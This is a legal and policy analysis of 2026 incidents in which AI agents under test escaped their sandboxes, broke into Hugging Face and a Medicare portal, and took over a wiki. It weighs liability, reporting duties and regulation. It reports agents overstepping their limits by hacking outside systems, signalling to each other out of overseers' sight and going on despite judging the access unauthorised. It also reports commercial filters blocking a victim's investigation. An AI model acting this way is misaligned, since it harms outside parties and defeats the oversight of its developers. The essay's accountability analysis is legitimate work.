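Otto reports that the US Justice Department section prosecuting Khlynovskiy says it has convicted more than 220 cyber and intellectual property criminals since 2020, or a little over 30 a year. Other federal and state prosecutors also bring such cases, but a sixteen-fold increase would overwhelm any of them if each break-in needed its own investigation.

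A hacker who attacks more often has more chances to make a mistake, and a single arrest can solve all of his crimes. If each break-in has a 2% chance of leading the police to him, a hacker who commits five a year has about a 10% chance of being caught that year, and one who commits 60 has about a 70% chance. The alleged ringleader in Seoul hacked at a slower pace for about a year, then sped up for 44 days, and was in custody within ten days of the end of that run. The reports don't show that the faster pace led to his arrest, but it can't have made him harder to notice.

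Newcomers are a bigger problem for the police. Twelve newcomers who commit five break-ins each do as much damage as one hacker who commits 60, but each of them still has only a 10% chance of being caught, and the police have to find all twelve. Newcomers also need an agent the most, so a ban that made suppliers turn them away would be most useful against them, provided that they couldn't get an equally capable agent elsewhere.

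## The Hugging Face breach: an intrusion nobody ordered

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents were looking for the answers to a test they were trying to pass. Nobody at OpenAI had asked them to break in, whereas the extortionist who used Claude Code intended his crimes from the start.

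The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it in a sandbox, a set of isolated computers without open access to the internet. OpenAI also turned off some of the safeguards that stop its models from hacking, to see what the models could do without them. An experimental model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of the damage, and agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, did some of it.

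Some of the test's tasks may have had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed during the incident. Lee and colleagues later gave agents impossible office tasks and saw similar persistence, but only in a simulation.

OpenAI also published a technical report with a detailed timeline. It matters legally because it shows what the company's staff had noticed before the break-in.

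| 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left messages for one another and reached the internet | One team saw both |
| 26–27 June | Took control of an internal server that supplied software to the sandbox | Traced an alert to the test, but advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Found the compromise, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July |
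| 8–10 July | Got back onto the internet and found login details for Hugging Face accounts | Did not detect it |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect it |
| 13–19 July | Attacked OpenAI's own research systems | Received an alert on 19 July and began an investigation |
| 20–21 July | | Stopped the tests, connected them to the break-in, told Hugging Face and then the public |

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained some private data and passwords for internal systems. OpenAI (2026) added in an update to its first announcement that the agents had used four accounts on four other services.

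Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an attack by an unknown party using AI agents, with more than 17,000 recorded events. The company replaced stolen credentials, rebuilt the affected servers and hired outside investigators. It found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site.

Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' filters blocked it because the requests contained real attack commands, so it had to run GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. Investigating an attack on your own servers is legal, so a good law-following agent would have helped. But a ban that developers satisfied with crude filters would have made the victim's investigation harder.

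OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It shut down the experimental model, paused some training of models intended for release, and began requiring automated monitoring whenever its stronger models use tools in training or tests. It said these changes were expensive and delayed its research. No court had ordered them, so OpenAI evidently had its own reasons to prevent another break-in, but those reasons hadn't been strong enough to make it take the same precautions in June.

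### What the agents wrote during the break-in

The agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked, and some of it would be damning if a person had written it. One noted that they were attacking an outside company with a leaked credential and that this was "arguably unauthorized", then carried on because it still needed a solution. Another wrote that they should not harm real infrastructure without authorisation, and paused. A different agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the paused agent treated this as permission.

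Other agents refused to take part. One described the hacking as "clearly unethical" and left, and some took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data. The agents that continued gained nothing by it. Many already had the answer they needed but believed that the test also checked how they had found it, which OpenAI's version did not do.

After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model would compromise infrastructure in the same kind of test, and found that the rate was more than 100 times lower when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. A regulator who examined only the commercial product could therefore have classed it as law-following while OpenAI was running a much less restrained version internally. A ban on selling or using agents that don't follow the law might also have missed this case, depending on whether testing counts as use. A ban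 on developing them would need a rule for developers who deliberately remove safeguards to measure a danger.

Anthropic's models, like OpenAI's, got out of their test environments that summer and breached other organisations, according to Stan's *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (2026). In October Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent the police a fake tip during a test, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*.

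### Whose intent counts under the hacking law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main US federal law against hacking, and it allows both prosecution and civil suits. Every offence in it requires somebody to have acted intentionally or knowingly. As the security expert Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow for *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, hacking a website isn't enough, "it's that you knowingly hack a website". These are the offences closest to the Hugging Face case:

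| CFAA offence | State of mind about the act | State of mind about the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information from a computer | Intentional access without authorisation | None required |
| Obtaining something of value by fraud | Knowing access without authorisation | Intent to defraud |
| Damaging a computer with code or commands | Knowing transmission | Intent to cause damage |
| Damaging a computer after breaking in | Intentional access without authorisation | Recklessness, or none for a lesser offence |

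Recklessness appears only in the last row, and only for the damage. That row covers someone who breaks in on purpose and recklessly crashes the computer. The break-in itself must be intentional, so someone who recklessly allows one to happen is not guilty.

An AI agent's intent doesn't count because the agent is not a person who can commit a crime. OpenAI is a legal person, but a company's state of mind has to come from the people who work for it. Under federal law, a company is guilty if an employee commits a crime in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. If an OpenAI engineer had broken into Hugging Face to improve the company's test results, the engineer would have been guilty, and OpenAI might well have been too. When an agent does the same thing without being told to, no employee intended the break-in, so the usual basis for convicting the company is missing.

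A prosecutor could try to combine what several employees knew, as a federal appeals court let a jury do with a bank's staff in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). Knowledge was also divided at OpenAI, where one team saw agents on the internet in May, but the leaders who handled the July compromise did not realise that agents were passing messages to one another. Even together, though, the employees knew mainly that agents were escaping their limits and attacking OpenAI's own server, not that they would attack another company. Courts have also been more reluctant to combine several people's partial knowledge to establish an intent to break the law.

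Wilful blindness is another possibility. The public interest group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI on 29 September 2026. LASST alleges that the agents "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's systems and that employees or officers caused this "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

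The published facts give this only modest support. OpenAI's responders investigated the June alert and took the compromised server offline in July, which people trying not to find out don't usually do. Letting the test continue after the alert looks more like carelessness, as does resuming it two days after finding the compromise. The company's internal messages could support a different conclusion.

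A second break-in of the same kind would be easier to prosecute. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the state's attorney general it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times. Each new incident makes it harder for the people in charge to deny that they expected it. But knowledge requires practical certainty, and a company could run a serious risk for a long time without being that certain.

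Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before anyone had connected it to OpenAI. OpenAI's August account mentions no criminal charge.

### Negligence and the loss it may not cover

Negligence doesn't require anyone to have intended the break-in, so Hugging Face's case would depend mainly on whether OpenAI was careless and whether the law recognises the loss.

The evidence of carelessness is fairly strong. OpenAI already had software that scanned its models' reasoning for signs of trouble, and used it on many training runs but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of this software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. The older version might have done worse, since OpenAI improved its monitors with hindsight. Still, in Shavell's terms, running the software on these tests would have been a cheap precaution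 against a large risk, because OpenAI had already paid to develop it.

OpenAI could answer that it had tested the sandbox and that the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws in another company's software. It could also blame Hugging Face's weaknesses and the users who had left their login details exposed online. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI put models it knew to be dangerous in an environment they could exploit. The June and July compromises make that argument persuasive, because OpenAI knew the agents had already found one flaw, even if it may not have been able to predict which one they would find next.

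Showing the right kind of loss is harder. Hugging Face seems to have lost mainly staff time, investigators' fees and the cost of rebuilding servers. There is generally no duty to avoid accidentally causing purely financial loss, as with the debtor frightened into paying $400. In 2019, the California Supreme Court refused to let businesses near a gas leak recover lost income, because the leak had not injured anyone at those businesses or damaged their property. Hugging Face could argue that a compromised server is damaged property, or that it had a special relationship with OpenAI, and a court might accept either argument.

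The CFAA, by contrast, lets a victim recover the cost of responding to an attack, which is the kind of cost Hugging Face had. But the victim has to prove one of the Act's violations, which require intent, and the Act expressly rules out suits for the negligent design of software. Hugging Face might not be able to recover the same costs under the law that doesn't require intent.

A contract claim might avoid this problem, because OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer and a customer can breach a contract without meaning to. Whether OpenAI did would depend on the terms and on whether a court treated the agents' actions as OpenAI's own. But most victims of a stray agent would have no contract with its developer.

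### Vicarious and product liability

The rule that makes employers liable for what their employees do looks attractive here because OpenAI built the agents, ran them and set their task. In most commercial cases, the developer and the business using the agent can each blame the other, but OpenAI was both. An employer can be liable even for something it has forbidden, if the employee did it as part of the job. A court could plausibly apply the same rule to agents that hacked Hugging Face to finish an assigned test.

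As with the debt collector, the doctrine requires a wrong that software can't commit, because software owes nobody a duty. A court could get around this problem with the fictive approach, since a human who broke into Hugging Face would plainly have acted wrongfully.

Product liability fits less well because OpenAI never released the experimental model to the public, and the version of GPT-5.6 Sol that took part in the breach was not the one on the market. Hugging Face had also not bought or used either model as a product, although product liability can protect bystanders. Even if a court treated the models as products, it would probably apply the same restriction on financial losses.

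Under strict liability, a court would not have to decide whether the developer took reasonable care. The lawyer Donald Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that agents will harm outsiders. If a careful developer's agents still sometimes break into other companies, negligence leaves the victims to pay. However, the existing strict liability doctrine for abnormally dangerous activities mainly concerns physical harm, and OpenAI's agents caused none. The Hugging Face breach is also weak evidence that the risk is unavoidable, because OpenAI had left its own monitors off.

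### The victim that did not sue

Hugging Face was better placed to sue than most victims will ever be. It knew that OpenAI was responsible, and OpenAI could afford to pay damages and had published a detailed account of its own failures. But Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wanted $100 million worth of computing power instead, according to the headline of TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that he asked OpenAI for this, and to release full details of the attack, after meeting its executives.

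This could have been sensible for Hugging Face, since the computing power was probably worth far more than a court would have awarded. A negotiated payment can also deter carelessness, if the company makes it. But the amount depends on what the two companies want from each other, and a hospital or a small business would have much less to bargain with. A private deal also leaves the law unsettled for the next victim. In Shavell's model, the chance that a court holds a firm liable depends partly on the chance that somebody sues, which can be low even when everybody knows what happened.

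The breach closely resembles the near misses for which Weil proposed punitive damages. It did limited harm, and OpenAI treats it as a warning of something worse. But courts can add punitive damages only if a victim brings a case, so the proposal needs victims who are willing to sue as well as frequent near misses.

Others sued instead, using claims that avoid some of these difficulties. LASST relied on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets people sue over unlawful or unfair business practices. Private plaintiffs must have lost money or property, and LASST argues that it did by diverting work and resources to respond to the incident. The state's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. LASST cannot win damages under this law, so it seeks an injunction against knowingly accessing other people's computers without permission and against unfair practices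 that threaten serious harm to the public. OpenAI said the suit has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

The unfairness claim against OpenAI could succeed even if the hacking claim fails, because a practice can be unfair without being a crime. LASST objects, for instance, that OpenAI turned off safeguards and then gave its agents tasks they could not solve in the intended way. A judge would still have to decide what fair testing looks like, which is close to writing a safety rule.

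California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it created a public nuisance and misled the public about its testing. Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the alleged practices, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified. Other states had already begun inquiries.

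Neither of Bonta's claims requires proof that OpenAI intended the break-in or that the state itself suffered Hugging Face's losses. Public nuisance is an uncertain theory, however. A California appeals court let local governments use it against makers of lead paint in 2017, but Oklahoma's highest court rejected its use against an opioid manufacturer in 2021.

Bonta is also seeking $2,500 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law, and the total will depend on how the court counts violations. If it counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000, a small sum for a large AI company. The penalty would be $2.5 billion if the court counted one violation for each of a million misled Californians.

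These lawsuits are enforcement after the fact, but they are partly meant to set rules for the future. An injunction requiring OpenAI to monitor its tests would work much like regulation in advance, except that it would bind only OpenAI and would come after a break-in. Both cases were in their early stages when these reports appeared, so they show that plaintiffs have arguments under existing law, but little about whether those arguments will succeed.

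### Is there a gap?

In October 2026 Weil warned, as Stanciuc reported, that an agent might commit what would be a crime if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". The Hugging Face breach supports him on criminal liability. On the published facts, hundreds of agents did what the CFAA forbids, and there may be no person or company to convict. His warning is less clearly right about civil liability, because a careless developer faces several plausible claims. A better example of harm without liability would be an agent that broke the law even though its developer took reasonable care.

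The Trump administration preferred existing law to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, argued that it works better. Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "creators are liable for what they build and generate". Negligence law can adapt to new technology without legislators having to predict every danger, and it rewards developers for finding better precautions than a regulator would have prescribed. But Bessent's principle is broader than existing law, which makes creators liable only if the victim can show fault and a recoverable loss. Hugging Face would have had trouble showing a recoverable loss.

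Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, took a position between these two at a Senate subcommittee hearing on 30 September. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that he considered the common law "flexible and adaptable enough" for new situations. He thought state tort law and the FTC's power over unfair and deceptive practices could hold AI companies accountable in civil court. He was more doubtful about criminal law, because hacking statutes require intent, and legislators wrote that requirement with humans in mind.

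Ohm still wanted Congress to act. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm said the Hugging Face attack was exposing gaps in the law. He suggested amending the CFAA so that people could sue developers and deployers for their losses when an agent commits a cyberattack. He also recommended strict liability for serious physical injury or death connected with such an attack.

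His CFAA amendment would address the mismatch that Hugging Face faced if it covered companies as well as consumers and did not require human intent. Strict liability for injury and death would not have helped Hugging Face, but it would matter a great deal if agents shut down a hospital, because a dead patient's family would need a court, while Hugging Face could at least negotiate over its costs.

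Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, compared agents to any other product that a company makes recklessly. He was preparing a bill on liability for reckless design. Other Republicans on the subcommittee worried more about falling behind China. The Democrats wanted mandatory safety standards, which would apply whether or not anyone had been harmed.

### Finding fault through the agent

Some scholars would fill the gap by giving legal weight to the agent's state of mind. O'Keefe and colleagues suggested that courts could infer it partly from an agent's written reasoning. In the Hugging Face breach, for example, an agent called its access "arguably unauthorized" and went ahead. A person who did that would look at least reckless.

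This is hard to apply to hundreds of agents. The agent that recognised the problem may not be the one that did the damage, and the agent that received the "GO" message believed it had permission. Courts deal with similar questions when many people take part in a crime. They could perhaps treat all the agents running on one model as a single actor, but then they would have to account for the fact that some of those agents refused.

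If an agent's written doubts could help convict its developer, the developer would have a reason to train the agent not to write them down. Investigators could then lose the kind of notes that OpenAI used to find out what had gone wrong. Courts would do better to combine such notes with other evidence, such as the agent's instructions and actions. Even a clear finding about the agent would establish OpenAI's guilt only if legislators also made developers answer for their agents' intent.

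*Operational Agency* instead uses the agent's observable design and behaviour as evidence about the people behind it. Pursuit of a goal stands in for intent, the ability to predict consequences stands in for foresight, and built-in safeguards stand in for the standard of care. A court would then map who influenced what and divide responsibility among the developer, the deployer, the user and anyone who had modified the model.

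For the Hugging Face breach, the map would point mostly to OpenAI. The company had trained the experimental model to be persistent, given it tasks that might be impossible and run it without monitors. Those choices are useful evidence of carelessness, perhaps even recklessness, but they would not satisfy the CFAA's intent requirement, because an agent's persistence in trying to pass a test doesn't show that an engineer intended a break-in. The framework organises evidence of human fault, so it helps least when the humans lacked the state of mind that the offence requires.

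The same article describes a Roman solution to a related problem. An enslaved person was not a legal person, but he could trade using a fund that his master let him manage. The master owed the whole debt if he had ordered the trade, but no more than the fund was worth if the enslaved person had only been managing the fund. The other party could therefore claim something even when the master had not ordered the trade. A version for AI agents would resemble the set-aside money that Hernandez Delgado describes, and the fund would need to be large if the agents could hack.

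Another option is to change the offences so that they don't require proof of intent. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) covers agents that are given a lawful goal and commit a crime to reach it. Krook doubts that punishing the agent would be practical. He would hold users responsible through offences based on intent, recklessness or, for commonly known risks, strict liability. Developers would face corporate governance duties and strict liability offences for public harm and systemic risks.

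A strict liability offence would have covered OpenAI's conduct, but it would punish a laboratory that had taken every reasonable precaution in the same way as one that had taken none. An offence of recklessly allowing an agent to break into a computer would fit the Hugging Face case better. The prosecutor would have to show that somebody at OpenAI understood the danger on 7 July and resumed the tests anyway. That might be hard to prove, but it is the right issue to argue about. The present CFAA doesn't make such recklessness a crime.

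Krook also proposes making it an offence to knowingly bypass an agent's guardrails. OpenAI had knowingly reduced its own model's safeguards, but its reason was defensible, since a developer that never tests its model without them may not learn how dangerous it is. Both this offence and a ban on agents that don't follow the law would need an exception for tests, with conditions on how securely a developer runs them.

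Krook traces the idea of a "responsibility gap" to the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who argued in 2004 that manufacturers can't fairly be held responsible for machines whose behaviour they can neither predict nor control. Society would then have to either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for what they do. But OpenAI controlled the network its agents ran on, the monitors and the decision to resume testing, even though it couldn't predict which company the agents would attack. Legislators can hold a developer responsible for those choices without banning the agent.

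## The Medicare portal breach: enforcement that depends on being told

Hugging Face noticed that somebody had broken into its servers and called in investigators before it knew who was responsible. Services Australia, which runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance, had no such warning when an OpenAI agent broke into one of its websites in June 2026. It learned of the breach 83 days later from an OpenAI email.

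The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and its task was to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, another government body, then hacked into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

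| 2026, Australian time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal at around 4 or 5 am |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
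| 15 September | Services Australia confirms that the weakness exists |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learn of the breach |

As far as the documents show, OpenAI didn't know what its agent had done for the first 54 days. It found out from a review of old test and training runs, which numbered in the billions. It took another 29 days to tell Services Australia, and the government took nine more to inform the Prime Minister's office.

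The government was responsible for part of its delay. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Prime Minister's department, found that official procedures worked well for malicious attacks but did not suit a novel incident like this one. OpenAI's email also referred to a "security vulnerability", and the staff who opened it first checked whether the vulnerability was real. The review found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate.

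### What the agent took

The agent retrieved public and non-public data, but the non-public data seems to have been fairly harmless. OpenAI said in its email that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, personal information or passwords, or deleted anything. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said that no personal details appeared to have been taken.

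The potential harm was much greater, because Medicare manages data on more than 27 million people, as VicNews' *An OpenAI agent hacked Medicare. Will anyone be held responsible?* (2026) points out. The agent had also reached three other government systems.

Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late disclosure, according to Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026). OpenAI apologised on 29 September and announced an Australian task force to prevent further attacks (The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026)). It admitted it "should have handled our response better". It had used AI to help write the email to Services Australia, according to a Guardian report cited in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI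 Medicare Breach* (2026).

### Why the silence matters to a court

A victim can win a lawsuit only if she knows something happened to her, can work out who did it and has enough evidence. A prosecutor needs the same things. Shavell's *q*, the chance of liability once the harm has happened, depends on all three.

Suppose an agent breaks into a company's computers and does $10 million of damage. The company has a 20% chance of noticing, a 50% chance of tracing the intruder if it notices, and a 60% chance of winning in court if it traces the intruder. Multiplying these gives a *q* of 6%. If the developer reports the break-in, the company no longer has to notice it or trace the intruder, and *q* rises to 60%. A developer that discovered half of its agents' break-ins and reported them all would raise the average *q* to 33%. Courts would then have to multiply damages by about 3 instead of 17.

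On the same numbers, a developer that discovers a break-in might keep quiet, because reporting it would raise the developer's expected damages from $600,000 to $6 million. A legislature could fine developers for silence, but it could collect the fine only when the victim had traced the break-in anyway, which happens 10% of the time. The fine would therefore have to exceed $54 million before reporting became cheaper than silence.

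Real companies have other reasons to report. An employee may leak the story, which would hurt the company's reputation more than reporting it would. In the Medicare case the damages would have been small, so OpenAI had little to fear from a lawsuit. But the calculation above would apply much more closely to a developer whose agent had copied millions of patient records.

Developers can also keep *q* low by not monitoring their agents. OpenAI took about a week to notice the Hugging Face breach, as Fortune (2026) reported, and almost two months to notice the Medicare one. A law that makes developers report only what they know would reward those who monitor their agents least, so a duty to report needs to come with a duty to monitor.

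This all assumes that nobody ordered the break-in. A user who orders a crime won't report himself, so any report would have to come from the agent's supplier, as it did in the Claude Code extortion case. Requiring suppliers to report their customers' crimes would help the police, but suppliers would have to read a great many lawful conversations to find those crimes.

### Logs, and who holds them

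In August, OpenAI was able to find the Medicare breach because it still had records of what its agents did in June. If it had deleted those records after 30 days, probably nobody would ever have known about the breach.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) proposes a way to investigate such cases. An agent may cause an incident because of how its developer built it, for instance by training it on dangerous material. It may have encountered something, such as a web page with hidden instructions that hijack it. Or it may have misunderstood the request. To tell these causes apart, an investigator needs the agent's activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and details of the tools the agent used. The paper recommends that developers and deployers keep this information and give it to investigators on request.

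The distinction would help a court decide who is liable. A flaw in training points to the developer and a hijacked agent to whoever wrote the hidden instructions, while a misunderstanding may make the user who gave a vague order partly responsible. In the Medicare case, the request to research medical spending seems too ordinary to blame, but only OpenAI had the full record of it. Services Australia's server could at most have recorded the commands it received, which would look much the same whether a criminal had ordered them or no one had.

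Most public knowledge about such incidents comes from the developers too. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, took 21 of the cases in its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* from Anthropic's published descriptions of its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Companies shared two more anonymously. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't report or "didn't catch". The count is therefore a better measure of what companies disclose than of how dangerous their agents are, and Anthropic may have more public cases than OpenAI simply because it publishes more.

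OpenAI has since published many more cases of its agents misbehaving. It had released 19 by mid-October 2026, most of them from May or June, according to a Fortune report that month. Outsiders had pushed it to disclose more. In early September a group led by the Nightingale Collective described how OpenAI's agents had taken over DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers. The researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, and rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

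OpenAI said it had treated misalignment, meaning behaviour its developers did not intend, "largely as a research question", and so had written up such cases in research publications (quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). For Hugging Face, it followed its ordinary procedure for security incidents and told the public a day after making the connection. This plausibly explains the difference. It is also a good argument for defining a reportable incident in law, because a company that decides for itself whether a break-in counts as research or as a security incident also decides how soon the victim hears about it.

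### Who had a duty to report

Several reporting laws existed in June 2026, but it is doubtful that any of them required OpenAI to tell Australia.

| Law | Who must report | What triggers the duty | Medicare breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's notifiable data breaches scheme | The organisation that holds the data | A breach of personal information likely to cause serious harm | Not OpenAI, and apparently no personal information |
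| Australia's 2024 cybersecurity legislation | A business that pays a ransom | The payment, within 72 hours | No ransom |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | A serious incident | Doubtful, since the harm was slight and outside the EU |
| California's frontier AI law (SB 53) | Developers of the most powerful models | Mainly incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic risk | Probably not |

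The Australian laws put the duty to report a breach on the victim. That is reasonable for ordinary hacking, since hackers can't be expected to report themselves. But when an AI agent breaks in without being told to, it belongs to a company with a security team, lawyers and a public address, and that company may be the only one that knows. The rapid review notes more generally that AI developers have the greatest visibility of how their models behave.

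European law does place the duty to report on developers. Fortune (2026), reporting on the wiki, gives the deadline as 15 days, or two days for the most severe incidents. Those numbers come from a code of practice for developers; Article 55 itself requires only that they report "without undue delay". The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki but would not say when, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met the deadline or reported after the researchers published.

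Fortune also wrote that no American legislation requires OpenAI to disclose such incidents. California's law comes closest, with deadlines of 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, but its definition of an incident is too narrow to cover most of the cases here. For example, an agent that quietly reads the settings of a foreign government's server would not count, because it has injured nobody.

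A notification deadline may not achieve much either. An audit found that Services Australia had notified the privacy regulator of 165 data breaches over seven years, 117 of them 50 days or more after it learned of the breach (iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*). OpenAI, which apparently had no legal duty to notify, took 29 days.

### What Australia plans

On 10 November 2026 the government accepted all 18 recommendations of its rapid review. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it plans a new AI safety regulator that could impose "significant penalties" on companies that break their safety obligations, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to notify the government rapidly of incidents. The obligations would apply during development as well as after release, which matters because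 the Medicare agent was internal. The government intends to introduce the legislation in 2027. Until then, the recommendations create no reporting duty and set no start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

Albanese had said in September that an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could be charged (Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026)). The Guardian has since reported that OpenAI will not be charged, according to Bot Mutiny. When a journalist asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, Albanese did not answer directly. Australia's basic hacking offence requires a person to intend the access and know that it is unauthorised, so a prosecutor would have much the same difficulty proving intent as under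 the American hacking statute.

One recommendation is to consider a new "failure to prevent" offence. A company responsible for developing an AI model would commit the offence if the model engaged in harmful conduct and the company had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Australia already has a similar offence for companies whose staff or associates bribe foreign officials, with a defence for companies that had adequate procedures.

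The offence would fill much of the gap for violations that nobody ordered, because the prosecutor would argue about the developer's precautions instead of its intentions. OpenAI had removed an agent's safeguards and released it onto the open internet, and took almost two months to notice what it had done. A jury might well decide that reasonable steps would have included monitoring the agent. As described, though, the offence covers only developers, so a business that deployed a badly supervised agent could not be charged with it.

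This recommendation also conflicts with the review's suggestion to protect developers who report incidents and near misses, on the model of Australia's "limited use" rules. Those rules restrict what officials may do with information that a company gives them after a cyberattack, so that companies feel safe sharing it (Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 28, 2024-25*). They suit a company that was the victim of the attack. If the reporting company caused the attack, strong protection could stop officials from using the best evidence against it, but weakening the protection would leave it with a reason not to report. A sensible compromise might bar prosecutors from using a prompt report as evidence but leave the victim free to sue, and remove the protection from any company that reports late.

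Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, wants the people who run AI companies to be criminally liable, because the companies are so wealthy that "it's almost impossible to fine them enough". But in Shavell's model, wealth makes a company easier to deter. The problem Walsh describes is that legal maximum fines are too low, and setting the maximum as a share of revenue would fix that. Personal liability would make more sense where executives gain from a risk and expect to leave before the company is fined.

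### Regulators in Washington and Brussels

Regulators can investigate without waiting for a victim to sue, and some can compel a company to hand over its records. This makes them better than courts at detecting violations, if they know where to look. By early December 2026, they had used these powers mostly to ask questions.

| Authority | What it can impose | What it had imposed by early December 2026 |
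|---|---|---|
| US Federal Trade Commission | Orders to change a practice, and large penalties mainly for breaking an order or a rule | Subpoenas and demands for testimony |
| White House Super Intelligence Force | Nothing directly by issuing a warning | A public warning |
| European Commission | Limits on market access, and fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Requests for information |

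In October, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported that the FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received such demands. Anthropic responded that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. An investigation can evidently put some pressure on a company before anyone finds a violation.

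The FTC's chairman has refused to treat AI agents as independent actors. That position matches the decision in the Air Canada case, and it fits the FTC's powers well, because the FTC doesn't have to prove that a company intended harm. If OpenAI's agents break into other people's computers, the practice the FTC would examine is how OpenAI runs them.

But the FTC has to show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, or that it misleads them. Hugging Face is a business, and the Medicare agent seems to have taken nobody's personal details. A deception case might be easier if a company told customers it kept its agents under control when it knew otherwise. The penalties for a first violation are also weak, because the FTC would usually have to obtain an order before it could seek more than $50,000 for each breach of that order.

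On 9 October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents with their models and repair any harm, and warned that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated", Stanciuc reports. The demand is significant from an administration that prefers liability to new rules, because liability can't work if victims don't find out about the harm. But a company that stayed silent about the next breach would not break any rule by ignoring the warning, and the government would have to punish it through some other power. Congress could make reporting a legal duty, with a deadline and a penalty, without settling whether to ban any kind of agent.

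In Europe the penalties are much larger. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models, up to a maximum of $300 million for a company with a worldwide turnover of $10 billion. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The duties on developers took effect a year before the power to fine, but the Hugging Face breach happened in July, before the Commission could issue fines, so OpenAI could argue that it may not be fined for that breach.

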